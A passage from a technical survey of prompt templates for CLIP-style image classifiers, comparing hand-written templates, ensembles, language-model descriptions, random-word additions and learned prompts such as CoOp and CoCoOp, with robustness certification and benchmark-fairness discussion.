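A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same within stated limits. It is easy to obtain for limits on CLIP's image vector $z$. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) prove in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* that moving $z$ by a distance of at most $d$ changes the margin by at most $d\,\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert$, where bars without a subscript mean ordinary length. With a margin of 0.04 and sentence vectors 0.69 apart, $z$ must move by at least 0.058 before the rival can win. The result is exact, but it doesn't show how small a change to the pixels could move $z$ that far.

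Yang and colleagues use the geometry to certify how far a prediction holds under a change that a user describes in words. For a photo of gyoza, they gradually turn the image vector toward "a photo of triangular gyoza" and calculate exactly where the prediction changes. The prediction stays "gyoza" for 77% of the way and then becomes "samosa". The certificate covers only this path through the vector space, and real photos may change differently. The share of the path with an unchanged prediction differed by 0 to 27 percentage points on average between such paths and ones fitted to real photos, depending on the dataset and attribute.

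To get a certificate for pixels, researchers can use randomized smoothing, which replaces the classifier with a majority vote. The computer adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p$, the vote can't change under any perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

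where σ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, the radius $R$ is 0.32. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation that changes every value of a CLIP image by 1/255 has an L2 norm of 1.52, so this certificate doesn't cover the attack in the worked example. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, and since the computer estimates $p$ from a sample, it holds with high probability instead of certainty.

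A new template makes a new classifier, which needs its own certificate. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, sped this up with a method they call open vocabulary certification. It stores the image vectors of the noisy copies and reuses them for every template. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet picture, this cut the time for each new template from 67 seconds to 1.4 seconds, with the same radius. A faster version stores only a normal distribution fitted to the vectors, but it gives no guarantee and sometimes overstates the radius. Neither version makes CLIP more robust. Nirala and colleagues measured the radii after CLIP's preprocessing had rescaled the colours, and report that robustness on the original pixel scale is quite limited.

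They had hoped to reuse certificates between similar templates, but among OpenAI's 80 ImageNet templates, even pairs with a cosine above 0.98 often had very different values of $p$. The large part that the vectors share could explain this. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.98 are 0.2 apart. If three quarters of the squared length is common to all classes, the part that distinguishes a class has a length of about 0.5, and a change of 0.2 could alter that part by 40%.

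Text fitted to the noise can make a large difference to the certified radius. In *PromptSmooth*, Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues tested PLIP, a CLIP-style model for pathology images, on nine tissue classes. They left both encoders unchanged and compared a hand-written template with learned prompts. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of images that the vote classifies correctly with at least the stated radius.

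| Text for each class | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written template | 49.4% | 20.8% | 11.0% |
| Prompt learned from clean images | 66.7% | 16.4% | 11.0% |
| Prompt learned from noisy images | 78.2% | 52.2% | 26.4% |
| The same, adjusted again for each test image | 81.8% | 74.8% | 48.4% |

With nine classes, guessing would achieve 11%. Learning the prompt from clean images helped only at the smallest radius, so most of the gain at larger radii came from the noise in the training images. This doesn't contradict the low estimate for rewording. A learned prompt can adapt to random noise because the noise doesn't depend on the weights, but a gradient attack on the plain classifier changes when the prompt does.

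The last row of the table needs more caution than the others. The smoothing theorem assumes one fixed classifier, but here the method adjusts the prompt to the image it is certifying. An attacked image would lead to a different prompt and so to a different classifier, a case that Hussein and colleagues don't discuss. The same doubt applies to their one test of wording, in which they added "noisy" to the prompt that each adjustment starts from. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 31% to 35%.

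## Experiments comparing templates with other untrained wordings

A template affects only the class vectors, so if the model and test images stay fixed, any difference in accuracy can be attributed to the wording. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (Allingham, Ren and colleagues, 2023) reports that ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet is 64.18% with bare class names, 66.92% with "A photo of {}." and 68.57% with the average of OpenAI's 80 templates. The single template added 2.7 points and averaging added another 1.7, whereas Radford and colleagues had measured gains of 1.3 and 3.5.

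The paper's own runs used slightly different image-resizing software from OpenAI's and scored a little lower. They also covered 11 other datasets and a LiT model, whose developers trained only the text encoder.

| Text | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, 11 datasets | LiT, ImageNet | LiT, 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 63.94% | 65.67% | 78.26% | 74.15% |
| "A photo of {}." | 66.37% | 68.13% | 78.22% | 75.45% |
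| Average of the dataset's hand-written templates | 68.31% | 70.67% | 78.55% | 77.73% |

On ImageNet, the caption "A photo of {}." had no effect on LiT's accuracy. Its effects on individual datasets vary far more than its average effects. With CLIP, it raised accuracy by 6.4 points on Oxford Pets and lowered it by 1.1 on textures. With LiT, it raised accuracy by 13 points on the satellite images of EuroSAT and lowered it by 8 on Stanford Cars.

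### Weighting the templates without labels

Allingham and colleagues wanted to replace the hand-written list for each dataset with one large pool and have a program choose the suitable templates. Their pool has 247 templates from OpenAI and LiT's developers, including specialized ones such as "a fundus image with signs of {}". A plain average over the whole pool does badly on narrow datasets, with 80.9% accuracy on Oxford Pets, lower than with bare class names.

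They first tried favoring templates whose sentences closely match the images. For each template, they averaged every image's highest class score over the dataset. On ImageNet, this ranked "a example of a person practicing {}." near the top. They suspect two biases in this score. Words common in the training captions, such as "person", may score highly with any image. Test photos also often contain people even when the classes are something else, such as types of places.

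To correct for both, they subtract the score that each sentence gets on average. With $z_n$ for the vector of image $n$ and $u_{k,m}$ for the sentence vector of class $k$ under template $m$, the template's score is

$$s_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_k \Big[ z_n \cdot u_{k,m} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a_{k,m} + b_{k,m}\big) \Big]$$

Here $a_{k,m}$ is the sentence's average cosine similarity with 20,000 web images, which stand in for CLIP's unpublished training data, and $b_{k,m}$ is its average cosine similarity with the test images. A softmax over the templates turns the scores into weights. On ImageNet, "itap of a {}." gets the largest weight, about 14 times what it would get if all templates were weighted equally. OpenAI had also picked this template first in its search, which used labels.

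Accuracy over all 16 test sets was 66.06% with equal weights, 66.92% with weights that lacked the bias correction, and 67.44% with corrected weights. OpenAI's hand-written lists reached 67.29%. The method therefore mostly undoes the harm from irrelevant templates and is about as accurate as lists that people had tuned by hand. A version that drops low-scoring templates reached 67.73%, but Allingham and colleagues chose its cut-offs by accuracy across the datasets, which requires labels.

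These weights are the same for every image in a dataset. Metzen, Saranrittichai and Mummadi (2023), in *AutoCLIP*, compute new weights for each image, so that "a drawing of a {class}" can count for more when the image is a drawing. AutoCLIP works as follows:

1. Give all templates equal weight and compute the class scores.
2. Work out how each weight affects the log-sum-exp of those scores, which is a smooth stand-in for the highest score.
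3. Change the weights by one gradient step that raises this quantity.
4. Compute the class scores again with the new weights and pick the highest.

A template gains weight if its sentences for the likeliest classes lie close to the image. The program sets the step size so that the entropy of the weights falls to 85% of its maximum. With 100 templates, the weights are then as concentrated as in an equal average over about 50.

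Metzen and colleagues compared AutoCLIP with equal weighting of the templates in 990 combinations of model, dataset and template set. AutoCLIP did better in 840 of them, and the mean gain was 0.45 points. The gain was almost zero with four templates and 0.57 points with 200. It was 1.15 points on Oxford Pets and 0.17 on ImageNet, but AutoCLIP lost 0.24 points on EuroSAT. AutoCLIP added 1.5 milliseconds per image to the 12.6 that the image encoder took.

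In simulations with artificial vectors, weighting all templates equally did about as well as AutoCLIP or better when each sentence vector was close to a sum of a class part and a template part. AutoCLIP did better when the two parts interacted strongly. This fits the geometry, since reweighting can change little if all templates produce nearly the same classifier. *CARPRT* (2026) gives each class its own template weights, also without labels. It also reports that the quality of the template pool significantly affects accuracy.

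### Averaging the vectors or the scores

In *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision–Language Model Adaptation*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue against averaging the sentence vectors. CLIP's image vectors reflect the background as well as the object, so the images of one class fall into several clusters. Among the pets, for example, they found a cluster of Saint Bernards, Leonbergers and Newfoundlands photographed near water. An average vector may lie between the clusters and match none of them well. They therefore keep 50 sentence vectors per class, score the image against each and average the scores.

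Most of their experiments train these vectors on labelled images. In one comparison without training, averaging scores instead of vectors raised accuracy from 69.69% to 69.95% on ImageNet, from 54.61% to 56.28% on textures and from 53.86% to 55.10% on EuroSAT.

The clusters can't explain these gains, because an equally weighted average of scores equals a single dot product with the averaged vector. The usual ensemble differs only in rescaling that vector to length 1. If Chen and colleagues changed nothing else, the gains came from skipping this rescaling. Clusters could matter if training changed the vectors or if the scores were combined nonlinearly.

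The direction of the effect also varies. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) compared the two kinds of averaging on its own model-written sentences and found that averaging the vectors did better overall. These results give no good reason to abandon the standard method when the classifier isn't trained.

### Descriptions written by a language model

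Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022) argue in *What does a platypus look like?* that a template has to fit every class in the dataset, so it can't mention the large eyes that distinguish a tree frog from other frogs. They also object that hand-written lists such as OpenAI's for ImageNet contain knowledge of the dataset, which a person with a new dataset wouldn't have.

Their alternative, CuPL, has the language model GPT-3 describe each class. The user writes a few questions, such as "What does a platypus look like?", and GPT-3 answers each ten times, at a setting that makes the answers vary. For ImageNet, five questions produce 50 sentences per class. CLIP encodes the sentences, and the program averages and scales their vectors as it would with templates. The table gives results for ViT-L/14 on some of the 15 datasets and the mean over all of them.

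| Text | Different sentences written by hand | ImageNet | Textures | RESISC45 (satellite) | Mean of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's templates | 175 | 75.54% | 55.20% | 71.10% | 73.43% |
| CuPL, the same three questions everywhere | 3 | 76.19% | 58.90% | 68.96% | 74.15% |
| CuPL, questions written for each dataset | 45 | 76.69% | 61.70% | 71.69% | 74.80% |

The version with tailored questions beat the templates on all 15 datasets, but the median gain was only 0.6 points, and textures, scenes and aircraft account for two thirds of the total gain. The version with three general questions lost to the templates on two datasets, cars and RESISC45. CuPL still requires some of the dataset-specific writing that it criticizes in templates. The better version needs questions for each dataset, and even the general questions name the domain where the class names need it, as in "Describe a pet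 boxer".

Pratt and colleagues also looked for signs that CLIP uses the content of the descriptions. They computed Shapley values, which measure how much each region of an image contributes to a result, on images with labelled body parts. Body parts mentioned often in the descriptions contributed more under CuPL than under the templates. For example, GPT-3's sentences about the Schipperke, a small black dog, mention its tail ten times, and the tail contributed more under CuPL. The content of the text evidently changes which parts of an image affect the result. It is less clear that this caused the higher accuracy, because CuPL also averages over 50 differently worded sentences, which helps by itself.

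### Random words in place of descriptions

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested that possibility on a related method by Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick, which adds short GPT-3 descriptors to the caption, as in "A photo of a waffle, which has a round shape." Roth and colleagues' version, WaffleCLIP, replaces the descriptors with random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m". Each class got 30 of these additions, which didn't depend on the class.

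With ViT-B/32, a single template averaged 57.34% accuracy over eight datasets, the GPT-3 descriptors 58.56% and the random text 58.57%, so the random text improved on the template as much as the descriptors did. The random text scored 0.2 points below the descriptors with ViT-L/14 and 0.6 points below them with a ResNet-50.

Each addition probably shifts the class vectors partly in a direction common to all classes, which cancels when classes are compared, and partly in a way specific to that class and that addition. Averaging keeps what stays the same about a class across 30 contexts. The variation has to come from the text encoder. When Roth and colleagues instead added random noise directly to the vector of the plain caption, accuracy never improved, as expected, because averaging noisy copies of one vector mostly gives that vector back.

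They also compared random text with 30 templates from OpenAI's ImageNet list, and tested both with a word for the domain added, as in "a photo of a food: a waffle". GPT-3 generated the domain word based on the list of class names. The averages cover 11 datasets. They left out the domain word on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and the textures dataset because GPT-3's suggestions for these were too general.

| Text (ViT-B/32) | Without domain word | With domain word |
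|---|---|---|
| One default template | 55.01% | not reported |
| GPT-3 descriptors | 56.05% | not reported |
| 30 hand-written ImageNet templates | 55.58% | 56.94% |
| 30 random additions | 56.31% | 57.52% |

Random text outperformed the hand-written templates, though the comparison is partly unfair because templates such as "a tattoo of a {class}" were not written for pets or aircraft. On Oxford Pets, the ImageNet templates lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 83.3%, and adding the word "breed" raised it to 87.4%.

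### Whether the meaning of the words matters

WaffleCLIP shows that descriptors can raise accuracy even when CLIP doesn't use their meaning. But another of Roth and colleagues' experiments suggests that CLIP does use it in some cases. When they gave each class the descriptors of a different class, average accuracy over eight datasets fell from 58.56% to 55.03%, more than two points below the plain template. If meaning made no difference, the wrong descriptors should have worked as well as the right ones. Giving every class the same random selection of descriptors resulted in 58.16%, because descriptors shared by all classes can't favour the wrong one.

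On average, correct descriptors improve accuracy hardly more than random text does. Roth and colleagues tried scoring each class by its best-matching descriptor alone instead of the average over its descriptors. This should have worked well if the details were informative, but accuracy across 11 datasets was 54.74%, lower than with the plain template.

The meaning of the domain word clearly mattered on Food101 and Oxford Pets. On Food101, "food" raised accuracy by 2.1 points and "breed" lowered it by 3.2; on Oxford Pets, "breed" raised it by 1.7 and "place" lowered it by 5.2. On EuroSAT, "land use" added 8.1 points, the largest gain of all, but "food" added 7.0, so most of that gain can't come from telling CLIP that the classes are kinds of land use. For birds, "land use" did slightly better than "bird".

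Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, designed a test in which averaging over versions of the class name can't raise accuracy. Only one sentence names the class, and the others describe it, such as "crispy brown crust" for apple pie. With ViT-B/32, GPT-3's descriptions raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.87% to 61.99% and bird accuracy from 51.69% to 51.79%. These gains are optimistic because, for each dataset, the paper reports the best result from several weightings of the class name relative to the descriptions.

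Accuracy rose to 53.80% on birds and 62.57% on ImageNet when each class used five descriptions from the same pool, selected to distinguish it from the classes CLIP confuses it with. The selection uses labelled training images, so the classifier is no longer untrained. The improvement suggests that the descriptions contain usable information, but that a language model can't tell by itself which of them CLIP will recognize in a picture. Without class names, CLIP classified 11.65% of ImageNet images correctly using descriptions written by another language model, Llama 3. With randomly assigned descriptions, it classified 0.08% correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

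Even without such a selection, descriptions can do better than noise if they are written to distinguish similar classes. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, FuDD, an earlier method that uses such descriptions, beat WaffleCLIP on all seven datasets, including by 0.9 points on ImageNet. FuDD used up to 1,842 descriptions per class and WaffleCLIP used 30, so part of the lead may come from averaging over more descriptions.

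Two other papers evaluated the text using measures other than accuracy. *If CLIP Could Talk* (2024) sorted the descriptions from experiments in which model-written text had beaten generic templates. For CLIP on flowers, 45% of the descriptions contained no information about the class, and only 20% contained visual information; on birds, 53% contained visual information. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represented each image by its cosine similarities to a set of texts and checked whether it had the same nearest neighbours as in DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. Random descriptors matched DINOv2 much less closely than meaningful ones, despite similar classification accuracy. Bare class names matched it best, which suggests that the name contributes most of the useful information in any of these sentences.

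### Results on newer encoders

OpenAI chose its templates by testing them on CLIP, and the LiT results show that the gains do not necessarily carry over to other models. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) repeated the ImageNet comparison on a much newer model. The template "itap of" scored almost one point higher than the class name alone, and averaging several templates beat any single template, as it had with CLIP.

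In the same experiments, the classifier identified 84% of the polecats in ImageNet's validation set with the prompt "A origami polecat" and 52% with the next best template, although none of the pictures shows origami. The word "origami" presumably moves the polecat vector relative to those of similar animals. Accuracy on one class can also rise because the classifier gives that label to more images of similar classes. Overall, the origami template did worse than "itap of a {class}".

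*FOCUS* (2026) tested six encoders on photographs of the retina. It reports AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Encoder | Condition's name only | "A retina with / without {condition}" | "A retinal image showing signs / no signs of {condition}" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.563 | 0.547 | 0.567 |
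| SigLIP2 (a newer general model) | 0.519 | 0.494 | 0.548 |
| MedSigLIP (medical) | 0.466 | 0.373 | 0.406 |
| FLAIR (retinal) | 0.696 | 0.798 | 0.822 |

Full sentences helped FLAIR a great deal but hurt MedSigLIP, which already did worse than chance when given only the condition's name. CLIP and SigLIP2 stayed near 0.5 with every wording, as one would expect if their image vectors contain little information about eye disease. The best phrasing for one encoder is therefore a poor guide to the best phrasing for another.

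### How much caption form, domain words and averaging contribute

ImageNet has no single domain for a template to name, so the whole gain comes from the caption and the averaging. For ViT-B/16, the caption accounts for about 60% of the 4.4-point gain and averaging for the rest. This split depends on adding the caption first, because none of the experiments included averaging many variations of a bare class name. The caption's share also varies greatly between models and was close to zero for LiT.

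The effect of naming the domain is easiest to see on datasets for which OpenAI wrote only one template, because there is no averaging. In Allingham and colleagues' runs, replacing "A photo of {}." with that template added 0.5 points on food, 1.2 on pets and 4.4 on flowers. Roth and colleagues instead added domain words to ensembles, keeping the averaging fixed. Averaging the hand-written templates had added 0.6 points over the default template, and domain words added another 1.4. For the random ensemble, the gains were 1.3 and 1.2. On specialized datasets, one well-chosen domain word therefore raises accuracy about as much as 30 extra sentences do, and sometimes more. The gain on EuroSAT shows that the word's meaning doesn't account for all of the improvement.

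Averaging works with almost any text that leaves the class name intact, which explains why "a origami {class}" can be useful in an ensemble for ordinary photos. It fails when many of the templates are wrong for the dataset, and weighting methods help mostly by correcting this. A user with no labelled images can avoid the problem by writing a caption that names the domain and averaging a few variations of it.

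## Comparisons with learned prompts on clean images, and why the template remains the default

Training on a few labelled images per class can produce a prompt without anyone choosing the wording. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced CoOp (Context Optimization), the first such method for CLIP-style models. CoOp clearly beat the template on the classes it was trained on but did worse than the template on other classes from the same datasets.

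### Replacing the words with trained vectors

CLIP's text encoder looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each token and processes the sequence of vectors. CoOp keeps the vectors of the class name and replaces those of the template's words with vectors that need not correspond to any word. The prompt for class $k$ is

$$t_k = [v_1, v_2, \dots, v_M, c_k]$$

where $c_k$ stands for the class name and $v_1, \dots, v_M$ are the trained vectors. Training works as follows:

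1. Fill the trained vectors with small random numbers.
2. Encode the prompt of every class and compute the class probabilities for some labelled images, using the same formula as with a template.
3. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the trained vectors, which means passing it back through the text encoder.
4. Move the vectors a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, leave both encoders unchanged, and repeat.

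With the default 16 vectors, training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. All classes share these vectors, so the finished classifier again stores one weight vector per class. Zhou and colleagues also tried separate vectors for each class, which did better on textures and satellite images with 16 labelled images per class, but mostly worse with fewer than eight.

The learned prompts are hard to read. Some of the words closest to the trained vectors fit the dataset, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for pets and "enjoyed" for food, but the words make no sense together. The average accuracy was 72.65% whether training started from the vectors of "a photo of a" or from random numbers.

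### Gains by number of labelled images

In *ECO*, Agnolucci, Baldrati and colleagues list CoOp's average accuracy over 11 datasets with a ResNet-50 encoder. They also test their own method, which trains four short prompts and averages their sentence vectors, as a prompt ensemble does with templates.

| Labelled images per class | Template | Linear probe | CoOp | CoOp's gain over the template | Four averaged learned prompts |
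|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.77% | 36.67% | 59.59% | 0.82 | 62.90% |
| 2 | 58.77% | 47.61% | 62.32% | 3.55 | 65.24% |
| 4 | 58.77% | 57.19% | 66.77% | 8.00 | 68.26% |
| 8 | 58.77% | 64.98% | 69.89% | 11.12 | 71.33% |
| 16 | 58.77% | 71.10% | 73.42% | 14.65 | 74.03% |

With one image per class, CoOp is barely better than the template, and a linear probe, which ignores the class names, is far worse. Averaging also helps learned prompts, mostly when labelled images are scarce.

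CoOp's gains over the hand-written template vary greatly between datasets. With 16 images per class, it gained more than 45 points on the satellite images of EuroSAT and more than 20 on textures, but 4.8 on ImageNet. It did worse than the template on food, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to wrong labels and odd colours in the training images. Training at this setting took 160 labelled images for EuroSAT, which has ten classes, and 16,000 for ImageNet.

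### Testing on classes left out of training

A template works with any class name, and CoOp's trained vectors can also be followed by a new class name. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) designed the base-to-new test in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* to measure how well the vectors work with new classes. They split the classes of each of the 11 datasets into two equal halves, the base classes and the new classes. They trained on 16 images per base class, then tested each half separately. A classifier tested on the new classes chooses only among those classes.

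The same paper introduced CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization), which was meant to generalize better. A small network computes a vector from each image and adds it to all the trained vectors, so every image gets its own prompt. The results below are averages for ViT-B/16. In the last column, the classifier chose among all the classes of a dataset at once.

| Text | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic mean | All classes together |
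|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 69.34% | 74.22% | 71.70% | 65.22% |
| CoOp | 82.69% | 63.22% | 71.66% | 65.55% |
| CoCoOp | 80.47% | 71.69% | 75.83% | 69.13% |

On the new classes, CoOp scored 11 points below the template on average. It trailed on all 11 datasets, by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by 21.5 on UCF101, a dataset of human actions. CoCoOp recovered most of the loss but still trailed the template on seven datasets. The template scored higher on the new classes than on the other half, but it was trained on neither, so this only means that the new classes happened to be easier.

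CoOp may fail here because training adjusts the differences between the base classes' sentence vectors until they separate the training images, but doesn't constrain the differences between other classes' vectors, which are produced with the same altered prompt. Across all the classes, the gains on the half used for training and the losses on the other half almost cancel, leaving CoOp 0.3 points ahead of the template.

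### What later work changed

CoCoOp's advantage over CoOp may not come from the images. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaced the vector computed from the image with fixed random noise, and accuracy rose on both base and new classes. Textual information about the classes helped much more.

Several later methods keep the learned prompt close to the template. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* reports that without this constraint, training CoOp on EuroSAT left the sentence vector for "river" closer to "forest" than to "sea or lake". The paper's method uses ChatGPT to suggest 200 additional class names per dataset, and penalizes the learned prompt if the similarities between classes differ from those under hand-written templates. In the paper's own runs, CoOp's accuracy on the new classes was 66.61% without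 the penalty and 73.75% with the full method, and its accuracy on the base classes rose slightly. Taking the target similarities from an ensemble of templates accounted for 1.5 points of the improvement. The full method is still half a point below the 74.22% that the single template achieves without training.

Learned prompts can now beat the template on new classes too. *Guided Prompt Evolution for Vision-Language Models Adaptation* (2026) compares its method with the template and ten earlier learned methods, and reports beating the best of them by 1.55 points on new classes. Progress on base classes has been slower. Accuracy there has almost reached a ceiling, possibly set by the image features, according to the overview *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (2025). The overview also notes that most studies of generalization use 16 images per class and few use one, two or four.

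Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*. They argue that CLIP's training already covered most of the usual test datasets, so these don't show how well a method learns from a few examples. When they first made CLIP unlearn the relevant knowledge, the performance of 13 few-shot methods fell by 55% on average. The template presumably depends on that knowledge even more, since it has no labelled images to make up for the loss, so this result doesn't favour it. But 16 images per class may achieve much less on a subject that CLIP's training didn't cover.

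### Adding labelled images without training

Labelled images can also improve a template classifier without any gradient steps. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Hard-to-Beat Baseline for Training-Free CLIP-Based Adaptation*, use Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method. It assumes that the image vectors of each class form a cloud around their mean, and that all the clouds have the same shape. The score of class $k$ for an image vector $z$ is then

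$$z \cdot w_k + \alpha\left(z \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k\right)$$

Here $w_k$ is the sentence vector from the template, $\mu_k$ is the mean of the class's labelled image vectors, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes the shape of the clouds of image vectors. α sets how much the images count relative to the text. The method only requires calculating means and inverting $\Sigma$. When there are fewer image vectors than dimensions, $\Sigma$ can't be inverted directly, so Wang and colleagues use a standard correction that makes it invertible.

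In the paper's few-shot tests on the 11 datasets, the method averaged 76.05% accuracy, against 75.83% for methods that require training. It beat earlier training-free methods by 2.82 points. One of those, Tip-Adapter, stores the labelled images in a cache and adds the cache's predictions to the template's scores.

"Training-free" needs a qualification similar to the one for "zero-shot". Wang and colleagues try values of α from 0.0001 to 100 and choose the one with the best accuracy on a validation set, so their method uses more labelled images than the stated few per class.

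A new class has no labelled images to average, so the method takes the 64 training images closest to the class's sentence vector and treats them as examples of the class, although they show other things. Which images it picks depends entirely on the template.

### Why the template remains the default

The template's main advantage is that it needs no labelled images. Users with only one or two labelled images per class have little to gain from CoOp, and those who do not yet know the final list of classes may get worse results by training it. They can apply a template to a changed list immediately. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), which uses "This is a photo of a [label]", points out that one can also restrict the classifier to any subset of the labels by ignoring the other scores.

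This flexibility depends on the text encoder having learned the words. The same paper translated its template and the class names of CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten everyday categories, into Swahili. CLIP's accuracy was 89.0% in English and 9.1% in Swahili, about the same as guessing.

The template's only computational advantage over CoOp is that it needs no training, since the text encoder runs only once for either a template or a finished CoOp prompt. CoCoOp needs far more compute because its prompt changes with the image. On ImageNet, the text encoder has to process 1,000 prompts for every picture. CoCoOp's developers trained it on one image at a time to fit it into a GPU's memory.

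The template also gives researchers a stable reference point. It involves no random starting values, choice of training images or stopping time, so two teams with the same encoder, images and text should get nearly the same result. *AttriPrompt* (2025) lists the template's accuracy as 69.34% on base classes and 74.22% on new classes, identical to the 2022 figures. CoOp's accuracy on new classes was 63.22% in the 2022 paper and 66.61% in the 2025 rerun, which used its own training schedule. That 3.39-point difference is more than twice the 1.55 points by which a 2026 method beat its competitors.

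Habit is another reason the template remains the default. *PPOM* (2026) still calls the base-to-new split the standard protocol, and *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold* (2026) still includes the template, CoOp and CoCoOp in its comparisons. A new paper that left out the template would be hard to compare with several years of earlier results.

### The templates in evaluation code and recent encoders

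People who train new encoders want to measure the encoder, so they keep the templates fixed. OpenCLIP's documentation page *Zero-Shot Classification* shows the function that measures ImageNet accuracy while a model is training. The function builds the classifier from OpenAI's list of 80 ImageNet templates. A comment in the code wrongly gives the number as seven, so anyone who relied on it would misreport the baseline.

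*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) prints the templates used to evaluate Meta's image and video encoder. The 80 for ImageNet came from the developers of another model, InternVL, and match OpenAI's 2021 list almost word for word, including "a origami {c}." and "itap of my {c}." The templates for videos of human actions include sentences such as "a video of a person practicing {c}."

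Using the same templates doesn't make results fully comparable. Bolya and colleagues fit each image into a square both by cropping it and by squashing it, and report the higher accuracy for each model and dataset. They do this for every model they evaluate, to be fair to encoders whose developers preferred one method or the other. But reporting the better of two results gives slightly higher figures than a paper would get by trying only one method.

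*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports ImageNet accuracy for Google's encoders without stating the templates. Its table also lists 68.3% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. That matches the average of 80 templates in Allingham and colleagues' runs and is about two points above their result for a single caption, so it probably comes from an ensemble. In the same table, SigLIP 2 leads its predecessor by 2.0 points at this model size and image resolution. Templates alone could produce a difference that large between two papers.

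### Is the template a fair baseline?

Studies of learned prompts usually compare them with one hand-written template per dataset, which is a weaker baseline than an ensemble of templates. The 2021 CoOp paper made a stronger comparison than most by also testing an ensemble of OpenAI's selected templates on ImageNet. CoOp learned its prompts from 16 images per class.

| Encoder | One template | Prompt ensemble | CoOp | Share of CoOp's lead that averaging removes |
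|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.18% | 60.41% | 62.95% | 47% |
| ViT-B/32 | 62.05% | 63.71% | 66.85% | 35% |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.73% | 68.74% | 71.92% | 39% |

CoOp is still more accurate on ImageNet, but more than a third of its apparent advantage comes from the choice of baseline. Results on new classes are closer, so a stronger baseline could change the ranking. The 74.22% baseline score is for a single template, and a method that beats it by one or two points may not beat an ensemble.

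A poorly worded template makes the baseline even weaker. Zhou and colleagues gained more than five percentage points of accuracy on Caltech101 by adding "a" before the class name.

*Beyond Templates* (2026) compares one simple template with descriptions written by language models on 12 satellite image datasets. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16, descriptions by the model DeepSeek raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 59.7%. With a larger CLIP model for satellite images, the same descriptions lowered it from 68.5% to 67.0%. Averaging several templates often produces a gain about as large as the one with ViT-B/16, so a comparison with one template can't show that the content of the descriptions was responsible.

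The baseline can also be too strong. In the CoCoOp paper, Zhou and colleagues object that people tuned the manual prompts "using *all classes* in the test data", whereas the learned prompts were trained on only half of them. OpenAI's researchers did use validation data to choose their prompts, but the objection applies to some datasets more than others. On ImageNet, Caltech101, Stanford Cars and SUN397, the baseline is the default template, which contains no information about the dataset. The templates for the other seven datasets name the domain or the kind of image.

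Separating the two groups changes the result for CoCoOp. The table shows the template's average lead on new classes, calculated from the published results for each dataset.

| Datasets | Template's lead over CoOp | Template's lead over CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|
| Four with the default template | 7.1 points | −0.6 points |
| Seven with a dataset-specific template | 13.2 points | 4.3 points |

CoOp loses clearly to "a photo of a {class}" on new classes, so hand-tuned wording does not explain its failure there. The template's lead over CoCoOp comes entirely from the seven datasets with specially written templates, and aircraft account for about two fifths of it. These datasets are also more specialized than most of the other four, which could make learned prompts generalize less well there whatever the baseline. Running the default template on all 11 datasets would separate the effect of the special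 wording from that of the specialized data.

Learned prompts also benefit from hidden choices. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* adjusts the strength of its penalty to the dataset, and Wang and colleagues tune α on validation images. Knowing that a dataset consists of flowers or satellite photos is weaker supervision than such tuning. The more serious problem is therefore that learned prompts are compared with only a single template. Adding an ensemble of templates to the comparison takes a few seconds of text encoding and requires no labels.

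## Tests on shifted images and on images carrying misleading text

A classifier can fail on images that nobody optimized to fool it, such as a sketch when it was tuned on photos, or an apple with a note saying "iPod" stuck to it. For sketches and other unfamiliar images, the template's wording affects accuracy but doesn't explain why CLIP handles them better than older networks. Changing the template can help more when an image contains misleading text. Mentioning the note in the caption, or adding one trained vector to the template, recovers part of the lost accuracy.

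### Effective robustness

Several test sets keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures, which researchers call a distribution shift:

- ImageNet-V2 repeats the procedure that produced ImageNet's validation set, with small differences in how crowd workers selected the images.
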